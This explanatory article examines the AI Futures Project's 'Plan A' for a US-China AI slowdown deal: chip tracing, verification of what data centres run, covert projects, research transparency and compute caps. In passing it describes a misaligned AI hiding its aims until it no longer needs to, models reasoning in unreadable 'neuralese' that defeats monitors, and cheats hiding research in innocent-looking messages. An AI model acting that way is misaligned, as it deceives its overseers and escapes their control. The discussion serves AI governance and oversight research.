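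The governments would therefore also have to bargain over quantities. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a commentary on LessWrong, predicts that limits on robots and compute will be the hardest part to negotiate. In the scenario, the US cap for 2032 is 80 million robots and the equivalent of 5 billion H100s, an Nvidia AI chip. There is no obvious formula for setting such caps. Caps based on population would reduce China's lead over the United States, while the United States would object to caps based on what each country had when it signed.

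### Whether China thinks it is losing

All of this assumes that the Chinese government believes it is about to lose. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* puts America's lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and leaves open whether it will grow or shrink. China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else. Even if eight months would be enough for America to dominate the world, Chinese leaders might not realize it. The piece doubts that a rising and confident power would decide within a few years that only one of the most invasive deals in history could save it.

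One of Plan A's authors replied that if China catches up, or doesn't realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal, this "significantly undermines" their argument that China would want a deal. He added that a smaller gap would give the United States more reason to want one.

The deal needs both governments to want it at the same time, which limits how much the second point helps. As the gap narrows, one government becomes keener and the other less so. Fear of losing control of AI gives both a reason to stop, regardless of which is ahead. The plan therefore depends on Chinese leaders taking that danger seriously, and outsiders disagree about how those leaders see AI. Thompson recalls that several experts long insisted that China was not "AGI-pilled", meaning roughly that it did not expect AI to match humans soon.

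The same critic thinks the deal is incomplete, because the authors explain in detail how each side could watch and destroy the other's chips, but not how the two would settle a dispute before either resorted to destroying chips. In the scenario, a training method is banned if a majority of nations, weighted by bargaining power, generally agree that it is unsafe. The critic asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis", and compares this arrangement unfavourably with the World Trade Organization, whose members have a procedure for settling disputes.

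The author replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better design if someone proposed one. He thought transparency would be a big improvement on the present, even if governments muddled through case by case. That may be true, but the critic was also worried about getting anyone to sign. An official in Beijing or Washington would be accepting a definite new danger, that a rival could cripple the country's economy, to reduce a danger from AI that seems vague and uncertain. An agreed way of settling disputes would make this easier to accept, but the critic expects it would be hard to negotiate because any procedure that suited one country would tend not to suit the other.

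### Resistance in America

Several people thezvi quotes think the scenario is naive about the American side. One of them, Poplicola, thinks Plan A gives too little weight to American hostility to China and to the American view that authoritarianism abroad is the real existential threat.

Kokotajlo agrees that the deal is somewhat unlikely but says that people have often been wrong about how quickly political opinion can shift. thezvi notes that in January 2020 hardly anyone would have believed that governments would soon respond to Covid with long lockdowns and trillions in cash. But Covid's victims were visible within weeks, and Kokotajlo warns that a misaligned AI might hide its aims until it no longer needed to. In that case, governments would not get the kind of evidence that moved them in 2020.

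The authors expect strong opposition from the leading AI companies. They think the companies will find reasons why the best plan for humanity is one that lets them keep accumulating power. The companies would have a lot to lose, since *Total research transparency would be nice* explains that everyone could see roughly anything that a company's own researchers can see, including training code and model designs. The *Executive summary* says the authors do not pursue the problem of company resistance further because they have assumed that America makes the right choices.

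### The estimate of 5 to 20%

The authors put the chance that Plan A or something like it happens at 5–20%, according to 80,000 Hours. This fits the AI Futures Project's description of the plan as "plausible enough to aim for". If the estimate covers only whether governments adopt such a plan, the 48% risk of breakdown lowers the chance of a deal that works well for ten years to 3–10%.

In a comment that thezvi quotes, Greenblatt says the plan is fairly robust to partial or poor implementation. He thinks verification and very strong transparency would help a lot by themselves, and that a worse version of the plan could develop into a better one.

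By 3 August, less than four weeks after the plan was published, Kokotajlo had changed his estimate of how likely policymakers were to adopt it. When Lawfare interviewed him about the change, he called the publication of a recent open letter "very encouraging". More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had published the letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Kokotajlo said OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it. He thought the companies had basically been following Plan D, the race to superintelligence, until recently, and were now saying "How about not plan D?"

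He also told Lawfare that he somewhat regretted writing a scenario in which nothing important happens before the deal with China. He now thinks America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match its rules. Domestic regulation might be easier to pass because Americans already want it for reasons unrelated to China, and the Chinese government would be more likely to join a system that was already working. On 80,000 Hours, he said that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's.

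If that is right, the analysts in the scenario are partly wrong, and America can do something useful alone, though not for long. Kokotajlo puts the American lead at about six months, so within a year or so Chinese companies might reach the point where America had stopped. They would then have nobody to copy, but they could also take the lead. A slowdown in America could allow time for negotiations, but a deal would still be necessary.

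### What happened in late 2026

The July letter is evidence against the AI Futures Project's expectation that the companies would resist, but Plan A would require much more of them. The letter calls for tools that would make a slowdown possible and does not commit anyone to slowing down. Companies give up little by signing it, whereas Plan A would make them publish their most valuable secrets. In September, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies went further and made commitments of their own, though neither the US nor the Chinese government had agreed to anything. Experts discuss these commitments in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026).

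In November, Amodei proposed a law for frontier companies in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. His proposal also includes the waiting period for new models. The power to block training is closest to Plan A's halt, but the government would use it case by case, and Amodei opposes a general pause. The law would apply only in America. Something like it could be the first step towards a deal under Kokotajlo's new order of events, though China would have to join later and the inspectors would still have to find the chips.

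David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December, meaning that companies shape the rules to suit themselves, usually at the expense of smaller competitors. Plan A is less open to this charge because it would force the leading companies to publish their methods and let others catch up. But it would give governments far more control over AI than Amodei proposes. Sacks was rejecting a domestic law, so his remark is weak evidence of whether he would accept a deal with China, but it suggests that the Trump administration is unlikely to take even the first step.

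The two governments have discussed a much smaller measure. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security, according to the newsletter writer Prompt Guy's *US & China Just Agreed On Something* (2026). Bessent had just met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, days before Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet at the White House. Fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the leaders' agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

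In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) judged a sweeping agreement unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. In July the Carnegie Endowment (2026) had suggested that the two countries share methods of testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade human control. Such cooperation would not require either country to declare any chips or stop any training runs, but it would give officials on both sides some practice in discussing dangerous AI, which hundreds of them would have to do every day under Plan A.

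## Locating the chips and checking what they run

Under Plan A, the United States and China each assume the other will cheat if it can. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander calls the agreement "trustless", meaning that each government's inspectors can check the other's promises, so neither government has to believe them. The inspectors take control of newly made chips, find the ones companies have already sold, move nearly all of them into whitesites, and monitor what the whitesites run.

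### New chips

New chips are the easiest to control because so few companies can design or manufacture them. The designers include Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, and the manufacturers include TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. The US and Chinese governments would tell these companies to supply only licensed customers, and both would send inspectors to make sure they did.

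The controls would continue after the sale. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that a buyer such as Google would have to register with the government, accept inspections and get further permission before reselling any chips. Without such rules, even a perfect count of the world's chips would soon be out of date.

### Chips already sold

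Most existing AI chips are in data centres the size of small cities, which use as much electricity as a power plant produces, so inspectors can hardly miss them. To find the rest, inspectors would use the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC to trace the chips to their final locations. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips this way.

Suppose 90% of a country's chips are in data centres too large to miss. To locate 98.5% of all the chips, inspectors would have to use records to find 85% of the rest. If only 70% of the chips were in such data centres, inspectors would have to find 95% of the rest. The estimate is therefore more believable if the industry concentrates more of its chips in giant sites.

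Chips can sometimes be traced even without the power to demand records. Bonifacic (2026), in *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center*, reports that Bloomberg journalists traced one rack of Nvidia's GB300 servers back to its manufacturer, Gigabyte Technology. But the chips had reached China despite American rules meant to prevent it, so record-keeping had not stopped them, and one rack is little evidence of how many others a search would find.

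Inspectors also have to decide how to count different kinds of chips. Analysts usually convert them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak number of operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses this measure but warns that it leaves out memory and software, which strongly affect a chip's usefulness, so two governments could agree on how many chips each had and still disagree about how much AI training those chips could do.

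Chips might eventually help by reporting where they are. Nvidia plans to require location checks at foreign companies that rent out its chips, but has given no start date, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, says such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to detect that a chip has left the country, but inspectors would still have to visit a whitesite to confirm that a chip is there.

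### Inside a whitesite

The operator of a whitesite has to register, accept inspections and protect the site very well against cyberattacks. If the site trains AIs, the operator must also enter basic facts, such as the size of each training run, in a public database and be able to prove that the chips are running the code they are supposed to. Eventually, cryptographic software on the chips would let either the United States or China stop them at any time. Alexander notes that this software might not be ready when the deal begins, in which case the governments would use cruder kill switches.

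During the halt, inspectors mainly have to check that a site is running inference, not training. Lui (2026) explains in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* that *AI 2040* proposes developing this kind of check first and verified training later. Verified training allows some training to continue, but it is technically harder because inspectors have to confirm that a run obeys the agreed restrictions, such as a limit on the number of calculations.

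One way to check inference is to repeat some of it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has published a design for this, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*. The data centre records each pass of data through a model, including the time and the hardware used, and commits to the records so nobody can change them later. Inspectors then choose records at random and repeat those calculations on several different computers they trust. If the results match, the inspectors know that the chips ran the approved model on that occasion.

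Inspectors need to repeat only a tiny fraction of the work. If 1% of the records were false, a random sample of 500 would have about a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) of including at least one false record. The sample can stay the same size as the data centre grows, so the method is practical even for a site that processes billions of queries.

Even if the records are correct, the chips could have done other work that was not recorded. The design therefore includes an account of the site's resources, which lets inspectors compare the recorded work with what the hardware could have done in the same time. It also calls for physical monitoring and cutting the site off from outside networks.

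Other researchers are working on ways to get independent evidence of what the chips are doing. A network tap, for example, copies the data travelling between chips so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists several unsolved engineering problems, including whether the light in an optical cable needs amplifying after a tap splits it and whether factories could make enough taps in time. It recommends starting with a demonstration in an existing data centre that runs only inference.

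The electric current a chip draws also depends on what it is running. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) found that this current can show whether a GPU, the type of chip most AI runs on, is doing its declared work or prohibited training. In principle, an inspector could make this check without reading a company's code or copying its model, which would make inspections easier for companies to accept.

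Cryptography offers another way to protect secrets. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system based on a zkSNARK, which is a short mathematical proof that a computer performed a calculation correctly. A company first commits to a particular model and can then prove that each response came from it. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. Inspectors would still need to know what the chips did when they were not producing responses. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's design, such proofs are a fallback until the technology matures.

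### What would be ready today

Governments can already look for chips using inspectors, satellite images, sales records and electricity use. The tools for checking what a chip runs are less advanced. According to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), governments that agreed to pause training today would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites to confirm that they stayed shut. Better tools would let the data centres turn back on. A halt is possible without them, but it would be far more disruptive because people would lose the AIs they already use.

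Alexander estimates that the monitoring technology would take one to two years, which is hard to fit into the scenario. The two countries make the deal in 2029, and Larsen writes that they resume building more capable AIs in January 2030. Engineers would therefore have to do much of the work before the deal, without knowing whether there will be one. Larsen says the plan does not depend on the January date, since the governments could stay paused longer if they were not confident in their safeguards.

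Some of this early work has begun. In May, more than 100 researchers and engineers met to discuss how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them, using methods including recomputation, cryptographic proofs and physical sensors (*AViD Workshop 2026*, 2026). In August, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described a small group of engineers developing the technology. IFP, a think tank in Washington, wants the American government to coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre and fund research programmes.

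A complete data centre would be a valuable test, because each tool covers only part of the problem and nobody knows how well the tools would work together at full scale. It would also be a chance to work on training checks. Lui worries that researchers and governments may put most of their effort into checking inference. If only inference checks were ready in 2030, governments could maintain the halt cheaply but would have no safe way to end it.

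### The missing 1.5%

Even if inspectors find 98.5% of a country's chips, the remaining 1.5% could be a lot of hardware. The secret Chinese project in one branch of the scenario has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. If these are the missing 1.5%, China has about 33 million in total, or a sixth of the scenario's world total of 200 million at the start of 2029. At Alexander's price of $40,000 for an H100, the hidden chips would cost about $20 billion.

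If inspectors keep control of the factories, the secret project cannot easily get more chips, while the legal stock becomes much larger once development resumes. For example, a country might start with 100 chips, 1.5 of them hidden. If the legal stock then grows 100-fold, from 98.5 to 9,850, and the hidden stock stays the same, the hidden share falls from 1.5% to about 0.015%.

The smaller share makes it harder for the secret project to overpower everyone else, who can run far more AIs. But it does not slow the project's research, because 500,000 chips can do as many calculations in 2039 as in 2029. Any estimate of when the project would become dangerous has to account for how fast it could improve its AIs with the chips it has.

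### Why a covert project would take more than a decade

One reader of the scenario worked out that the secret project would reach top-expert-dominating AI in about 2043 and superintelligence a year later. The deal begins only about a year before the open race would have produced superintelligence, so the reader was baffled that the remaining work would take the secret project more than ten years.

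One author replied that compute largely determines how fast AI research goes. In the scenario, about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents are doing AI research in 2029, while the secret project has only 500,000. Larsen says the team's best guess is that an intelligence explosion would go about six times slower with a tenth of the compute, with an 80% confidence interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

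A rough calculation shows how this could produce a delay of more than a decade. Suppose the leading company in the open race would have had 20 million H100-equivalents for research, 40 times as many as the secret project. If each tenfold cut in compute makes research six times slower, a 40-fold cut makes it about 18 times slower (6^1.6, because 40 is about 10^1.6). An intelligence explosion that would have taken the company one year would then take the project 18. The ends of Larsen's interval give 7 and 28 years. This assumes the same rule holds for cuts much larger than tenfold, which nobody has tested.

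The team's forecast falls well within that range, but so does a secret project that succeeds in 2037, three years before the scenario's handoff. Larsen acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

The forecast also depends on how much the project can learn from everyone else. Under total research transparency, it can read nearly all the research that the lawful companies publish. To limit this help, Plan A calls for companies to improve their AIs mainly by using more compute rather than by finding better algorithms, because a project with few chips can copy an algorithm but would still lack the compute.

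The project must also have no way to get a finished model. If it stole the weights of an advanced AI, it could skip years of research. Larsen writes that the plan depends somewhat on the governments eventually agreeing about whether they can prevent such theft. Distillation, or training one AI on another's outputs, creates a similar problem. Larsen wants researchers to find better ways to limit how much a project could gain from it.

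The project's chips may also wear out. One commenter on the plan thought that most AI chips break after about five years of use. If so, a project that started in 2029 would lose most of its chips by the mid-2030s unless it replaced them, and Plan A's forecast could be too pessimistic.

Plan A also predicts that the project would not stay secret for the whole period. It expects that by 2040, reliable lie detectors and monitoring that protects privacy will have made governments very confident that no covert project exists. Even without this technology, it says governments would very probably detect a project of that size, though it makes this prediction with less confidence. If the forecast of more than a decade is wrong, detection is the main thing left to stop the project.

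### If a better algorithm makes small clusters sufficient

Some critics think controlling data centres is not enough. One commenter argued that if AI researchers can keep communicating freely, they will probably discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The commenter wanted governments to restrict who may learn about advanced AI research, as the United States has done with some work on radar and nuclear weapons.

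If a new algorithm made every chip 40 times as productive, the secret project in the calculation above would have as much effective compute as the leading company had before the deal. It could do its 18 years of work in about one year. The deal would then be in danger even if inspectors had found 98.5% of the chips, as planned.

One author replied that Plan A already includes significant efforts to slow algorithmic progress. The author was willing to consider stricter limits if governments had the political will, but warned that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI systems were safe. Even if secrecy kept an extremely efficient algorithm from everyone except American and Chinese officials, either government could still run it without the other noticing.

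The disagreement is mainly about whether researchers can find such an algorithm without a lot of compute. Another commenter estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, meaning that researchers need large amounts of compute to discover it or benefit from it. If that is roughly right, controlling the chips also controls most of the research. The critic was concerned about the other 10%, where a single large discovery could matter more than years of ordinary progress. Plan A reduces this risk but includes no good response if the discovery happens.

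Ordinary consumer devices are a smaller worry for now. According to Astral Codex Ten, the largest successful training run on chips in scattered locations reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, and it used specialised AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer hardware would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, which no government could organise secretly. But if progress halved the requirement every year, it would fall to 0.005–0.01% after ten years, and a secret effort would be more plausible.

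More consumer hardware would have a similar effect. Plan A suggests that if production looked likely to reach about twice its present level, governments could limit it with tradable permits, require manufacturers to redesign their chips so that they could not train AI, or do both. At current growth rates, production would reach that level in the mid-2030s.

### What American chip rules already require

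The United States already regulates AI chips quite heavily. In January 2026, the Trump administration adopted rules that require chipmakers to verify their customers' identities and make sure those customers verify their own customers. Chipmakers must also certify the physical security of the places where the chips go, and an independent laboratory must test the chips' performance. Alexander describes these rules as part of a policy for selling certain chips to China.

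On 16 November, the Commerce Department added a licensing rule for advanced chips in overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). Chinese companies had been renting chips abroad that they could not import. The government wanted to stop them from using the cloud to get around its controls on physical exports (Haslam, *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*, 2026). The measures also require overseas data centres to identify their end users, according to V³ Aware's *Trump administration issues end-user ID rule for overseas data centers*.

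| | American rules in 2026 | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Limit China's access to advanced chips | Let both countries verify a shared slowdown |
| Who inspects | American authorities and the companies themselves | Inspectors from both countries |
| Where the rules apply | Exports and certain overseas data centres | Nearly all AI chips, including those in the US |
| What officials check | Who receives or uses the chips | Location, users and the work the chips do |

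The American rules would give Plan A's inspectors a useful start, since companies already have to collect some of the records needed to trace chips. But the rules also give China a reason to build its own supply chain and to keep quiet about the American chips it has, while Plan A needs the Chinese government to help inspectors find them.

### Is this a surveillance state?

Several critics have called Plan A's chip controls an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". Alexander replies on Astral Codex Ten that the rules mostly mean more paperwork for chip factories and the owners of large data centres.

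Alexander compares the chip controls to the American rules for controlled substances such as Xanax and Adderall. Manufacturers and pharmacies must register, accept inspections and keep their stocks secure, and pharmacies enter each sale in a state database. Doctors and patients find this extremely annoying, and it sometimes contributes to shortages, but Alexander does not think it has made America a dictatorship. AI chips should be easier to regulate because fewer and larger companies make them. He guesses that the controls would raise chip prices by a few per cent, which is small compared with the roughly 30% annual fall in the price of a given amount of computing power.

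Alexander guesses that the AI chip industry is at around the 50th percentile of American industries for annoying regulation and that Plan A would move it to about the 95th. His own first estimate was from the 40th to the 75th, while a chip expert he consulted said from the 20th to the 95th.

Comparing chips to medicines works well for tracing and inspection, but less well for the software that would let either government stop the chips. No foreign government can switch off an American pharmacy, but a decision in Beijing could cut off people who depend on AI for their work, even if nobody had monitored them. The comparison does not settle this problem, which is more about power than surveillance.

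After 2030, Plan A would also bar large companies from training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Alexander does not count this as surveillance, because nobody would search private computers for existing models, but he calls it "a genuine cost to freedom". Plan A tries to compensate by requiring total research transparency, which would let others with enough compute build comparable models. Alexander worries that a less idealistic government might adopt the ban without the publication requirement, which would concentrate power in the way the plan is supposed to prevent.

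His argument also depends on dangerous training needing large numbers of specialised chips, which lets inspectors leave ordinary people's devices alone. If a better algorithm removed that need, governments could verify the deal only by monitoring or modifying ordinary computers, and the critics' description of Plan A would become much more accurate.

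## Resuming development under published research and shared limits

When the halt ends in the early 2030s, the companies that built AI before the halt resume development. Neither government takes them over, and they keep their data centres and customers. But they may train new models only where both governments' inspectors can watch, and they must stop at a capability limit that applies to everyone. They also publish nearly everything they learn.

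### Two kinds of data centre

*AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to the scenario, divides data centres by purpose. Inference data centres run finished models for customers, while research data centres train new models and run experiments. An inference data centre may run only approved models. Customers can send it any request, but only the model's verified answers may leave, so the weights stay inside.

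Research data centres are more dangerous because somebody could start an intelligence explosion in one. Plan A would put them on large campuses, each shared by several companies, where American and Chinese auditors would make sure that every company logs what it does. AIs that help with AI research would also have to run there, because they need direct access to the research chips. They would work under stricter controls than the AIs that customers use.

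Anyone can rent compute on a campus and do whatever a company's own researchers can do, such as experimenting on a half-trained model or following measurements of its training progress. In 2026, most researchers outside the leading companies can work with a model only after a company finishes and releases it.

### What becomes public

A sealed database holds a model's weights, the numbers it computes while it works, and some of the training data and settings. Nobody may look inside it, including the company's researchers. Everything else, such as code, prompts and the AIs' written reasoning, goes into an internal database that people can query, and anything in it can become public on request.

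Plan A would limit the data leaving the research data centres to about one megabyte a second, to protect the sealed records. People would bid at auction for a share of this bandwidth, and a free public database would keep a copy of whatever they took out. If someone paid for an AI to search the records and write a short report on a field of research, anyone could read it.

A megabyte holds about as much text as a long novel, so a description of a new training method would get out almost immediately. Weights are far bigger. Even after winning every auction, a thief would need about 116 days to send out 10 terabytes of them, and would be putting a copy in the public database the whole time. An easier target is the connection companies use to move finished models from the research campuses to the inference data centres, which has to be much faster and isn't protected by the limit on public data.

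Plan A keeps model weights secret partly to deny them to covert projects. A leak would also make misuse easier, since anyone with a model's weights can train away its safeguards. Plan A says a leak wouldn't necessarily be fatal, but that securing the weights will probably be necessary once AIs are as capable as the top human experts.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that customers' conversations with AIs would stay private, but the supplement makes some large exceptions. An AI that designs robots or chips, or does research that could help someone engineer a pandemic, has to log its work. Guards carry these logs, along with some ordinary conversations, to the research campuses for safety researchers to study. Companies may run an AI without keeping any record only if it is behind the frontier, so people who want complete privacy have to use an older model.

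### What outsiders could do with the research

Ajeya Cotra works at METR, which recently reported on the risk of AI companies losing control of their systems. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra describes how hard it was to get the information. METR had to work out its argument in advance and show that each question was obviously connected to misalignment. It could ask whether a company's models reasoned in "neuralese" (internal numbers instead of English), and all four participating companies said theirs did not. But it could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the staff whether they knew of any doors that might be unlocked.

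Lawyers and communications staff then reviewed the companies' answers, and for months only a few people at METR could discuss all the evidence. When they were able to talk to other researchers, they heard many considerations that had not occurred to them. If the research were public, outsiders could discuss it from the first day and wouldn't need to guess beforehand which facts would matter.

Publication would also let far more people work on alignment. In 2026, only a small fraction of people with the right skills have access to the latest models, and the rest are in universities, nonprofits or companies that have fallen behind. However, Plan A warns of "safety theater". A company might avoid testing its models for bad behaviour if it could not hide the results. This seems manageable under the plan's rules, since outsiders could rent compute and run the tests themselves.

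Cotra thinks that under total research transparency, it would be almost trivial to check whether companies were avoiding a practice once people agreed it was dangerous, because anyone could look. Several companies, for example, have said they try not to put too much training pressure on their models' written reasoning, but some have admitted doing so by accident. At present the public depends on the company to disclose such a mistake. With full transparency, researchers at rival companies could spot it as it happened, and they would have the expertise and motive to complain. Regulators could therefore write looser rules, without having to foresee every loophole.

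A cheat would also find it harder to plan around a crowd than around a few overworked auditors, because nobody can predict what thousands of strangers will look for in the logs. But cheating would still be possible. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement cites a footnote in which the project concedes that a cheat could hide research in innocent-looking messages. The commenter wants an estimate of how much could get through this way, to match the precise figures the project gives for verifying chips.

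Publishing research removes the leading company's main advantage over its competitors. Kokotajlo expects other companies and countries to catch up without much further help if nobody can have an intelligence explosion and everybody has to publish. By the mid-2030s in the scenario, AI is an ordinary product with many equivalent suppliers, and buyers can look up how a model was made. A company or government would find it very hard to train secret loyalties into a model because its training record would be public.

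The AI Futures Project also hopes that companies will lose interest in some dangerous research. A company that developed neuralese today might gain an edge over its rivals, but it would no longer be able to read its models' reasoning. If it had to publish the method, it would still lose that ability, and its edge would last only until the others copied the method.

### Why not publish less?

Plan A considers two more secretive systems. Under filtered transparency, researchers would work inside a secure site, and the public would see only reports that both governments had approved and partly blacked out. Algorithmic security would also stop the researchers and auditors from leaving the site or sending any information out.

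The table gives the authors' very rough guesses of how much algorithmic progress would leak under each system. The last column is an illustration that assumes the lawful companies make their algorithms 100 times as efficient during the deal, and that the leaked share applies to those two orders of magnitude.

| System | Share of progress that leaks | Efficiency gain for a covert project |
|---|---|---|
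| Total research transparency | 67% | About 22-fold |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | About 9-fold |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | About 2-fold |

Even when companies publish their research, some progress stays inside them because it consists of enormous training datasets. Filtered transparency still leaks almost half of progress, because researchers remember ideas when they go home. In the example, publishing everything makes a covert project about two and a half times as efficient as it would be under filtered transparency. That is a real drawback, but the secret Chinese project in the scenario has only about a two-hundredth of the chips doing AI research worldwide in 2029, so it would still be far behind.

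To cut the leak to 14%, governments would have to confine researchers for years and trust the auditors confined with them, since nobody outside could judge whether the work was safe. Plan A chooses total research transparency because its authors worry more about bad regulation than about covert projects.

Another commenter objects that governments cannot take back what they have published, and that people this uncertain about the right policy should prefer one they can change later. This is a good argument for starting with filtered transparency and opening up gradually. The drawback is that the Consortium would write its first rules when it had the least experience and the least outside help.

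Cotra calls total research transparency "a very tall order" and expects the world will probably have to settle for a more limited system built on independent auditors. METR's work is meant as a prototype of such a system. Getting companies to accept auditors would be much easier, but most of the benefits above would shrink, because they come from opening the research to people whom neither the companies nor the governments have chosen.

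### How the limit rises

The Consortium has to draw up a schedule of capabilities, decide which algorithms to allow, and judge whether a line of research would help safety enough to justify making AI more capable.

Companies have to support their plans with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system will not cause a catastrophe. For example, if a company wants to train a model that is better at running long projects by itself, its safety case might rest on tests of earlier models and on a second AI that watches the new one. Because the research is public, academics and rival companies can look for mistakes in the argument before the Consortium decides. If the Consortium is satisfied, it raises the limit for everyone, not just the company that asked.

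This requires much more of governments than a shutdown does, because they have to make a new judgement each time the limit goes up, and one bad judgement could be enough to lose control. Kokotajlo expects developers would have to halt and reassess several times on the way to superintelligence, and might have to restart some training runs with a different design.

### More chips instead of better algorithms

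Companies have always improved their AIs both by training them with more compute and by finding better algorithms and data. In the scenario, the Consortium tries to make most of the improvement come from compute.

One reason is that today's leading models write out much of their reasoning in words that people can read. A company can train a larger model of the same design and keep this advantage, though what the model writes won't necessarily be honest. A new algorithm might be more efficient precisely because it doesn't reason in words, and then the people monitoring the AI would lose their best view of what it was planning.

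Hardware is also harder to steal than algorithms. A researcher can memorize a new algorithm and take it elsewhere, while a covert project that wants a million more chips has to get them from a factory monitored by inspectors. Governments can count chips, choose where they go and destroy them if the deal fails, but they can't do any of this with an idea. However, chips accumulate, so Tom Davidson would favor progress in algorithms over growth in hardware.

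The Consortium cannot completely stop algorithms from improving, and one author says it is probably impossible to solve alignment without making some progress on algorithms as a side effect. But some improvements, such as software tuned to a particular kind of chip and huge collections of practice tasks for training AIs, would be of little use to a covert project because they are hard to transfer.

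The Consortium may also find it difficult to hold back algorithmic progress in the early 2030s while giving researchers far more compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that investment in compute produces algorithmic progress too, since researchers need chips to test their ideas.

Limiting the share of compute that companies use for research would help. Kokotajlo suggests a policy to pursue now, in which companies might have to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and 20% for research. In the scenario, about half of the world's AI chips are doing research in 2029. Cutting that share to 20% would be a large reduction at first, but if the total number of chips then grew fivefold in a year, research would have twice as many chips as before the cut. The Consortium would have to keep lowering the share or set a fixed limit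 on the amount of compute used for research.

### How fast compute grows

In Plan A, compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year from 2030 to 2033, and by 0.1 to 0.3 a year from 2034 to 2040. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so growth of 0.7 orders of magnitude multiplies compute by 10^0.7, or about five. Adding the yearly figures gives the total growth in orders of magnitude over several years.

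| Period | Growth each year | Total in orders of magnitude | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 to 2033 | 0.7 (5-fold) | 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 | 126-fold |
| 2034 to 2040, slowest | 0.1 (1.26-fold) | 7 × 0.1 = 0.7 | 5-fold |
| 2034 to 2040, middle | 0.2 (1.6-fold) | 7 × 0.2 = 1.4 | 25-fold |
| 2034 to 2040, fastest | 0.3 (2-fold) | 7 × 0.3 = 2.1 | 126-fold |

Compute therefore grows roughly 100-fold by 2033. It can grow another 100-fold by 2040, for a total increase of about 10,000-fold, but only if the growth rate stays near the top of the range every year. At the middle rate, the total increase would be closer to 3,000-fold.

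The first period fits the scenario's other numbers reasonably well. The American cap for 2032, 5 billion H100-equivalents, is 25 times the world's stock at the start of 2029, which matches two years of fivefold annual growth. The second period is harder to reconcile with Kokotajlo's account on 80,000 Hours, in which the number of AIs doubles once or twice a year during the mid-2030s stop. Even at the fastest rate, compute doubles only once a year. For the number of AIs to double twice in a year, companies would have to move chips from research to running AIs, or find ways to run each AI with less compute, which is itself a kind of algorithmic progress.

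Whitfill and colleagues model how growth in compute affects an AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete. They derive that the time horizon's growth rate must be proportional to that of compute. If time horizons doubled every four months while compute grew by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, they would then double every fourteen months if compute grew by only 0.2. Chip limits would therefore slow AI considerably on their own. But the model rules out an explosion driven by software alone, the case that most worries the AI Futures Project.

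### Publication may speed research up

The AI Futures Project expects companies to put less effort into algorithms when they can't keep the results to themselves. A commenter on the project's announcement noted that published research would be a public good, which markets tend to undersupply. An author replied that the reduced effort was an intended benefit of the plan.

The history of AI suggests that the effect could be weak. Another commenter points out that Google researchers published the transformer, the design OpenAI and Anthropic built their success on, and argues that most earlier breakthroughs also became public soon after discovery. Many researchers want to publish, and DeepMind and OpenAI reportedly had to allow it in their early years to attract good people. Romeo Dean, one of Plan A's authors, found this argument compelling when a podcast host put it to him, and said that "the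 load-bearing part" of the slowdown in algorithms would have to come from regulation.

Published methods would also reach people who don't intend to follow the rules. Plan A would stop large companies from training new open-weight models after 2030, but nobody can recall the models that people have already downloaded, and one reader worries that new techniques could make those dangerous. Plan A's main protection against leaking algorithms is to prevent new ones from being developed. That is sensible, since undeveloped methods can't be stolen, but regulators cannot ban a particular idea before anyone has had it. They would have to ban whole directions of research, including some that would have turned out to be harmless or useful.

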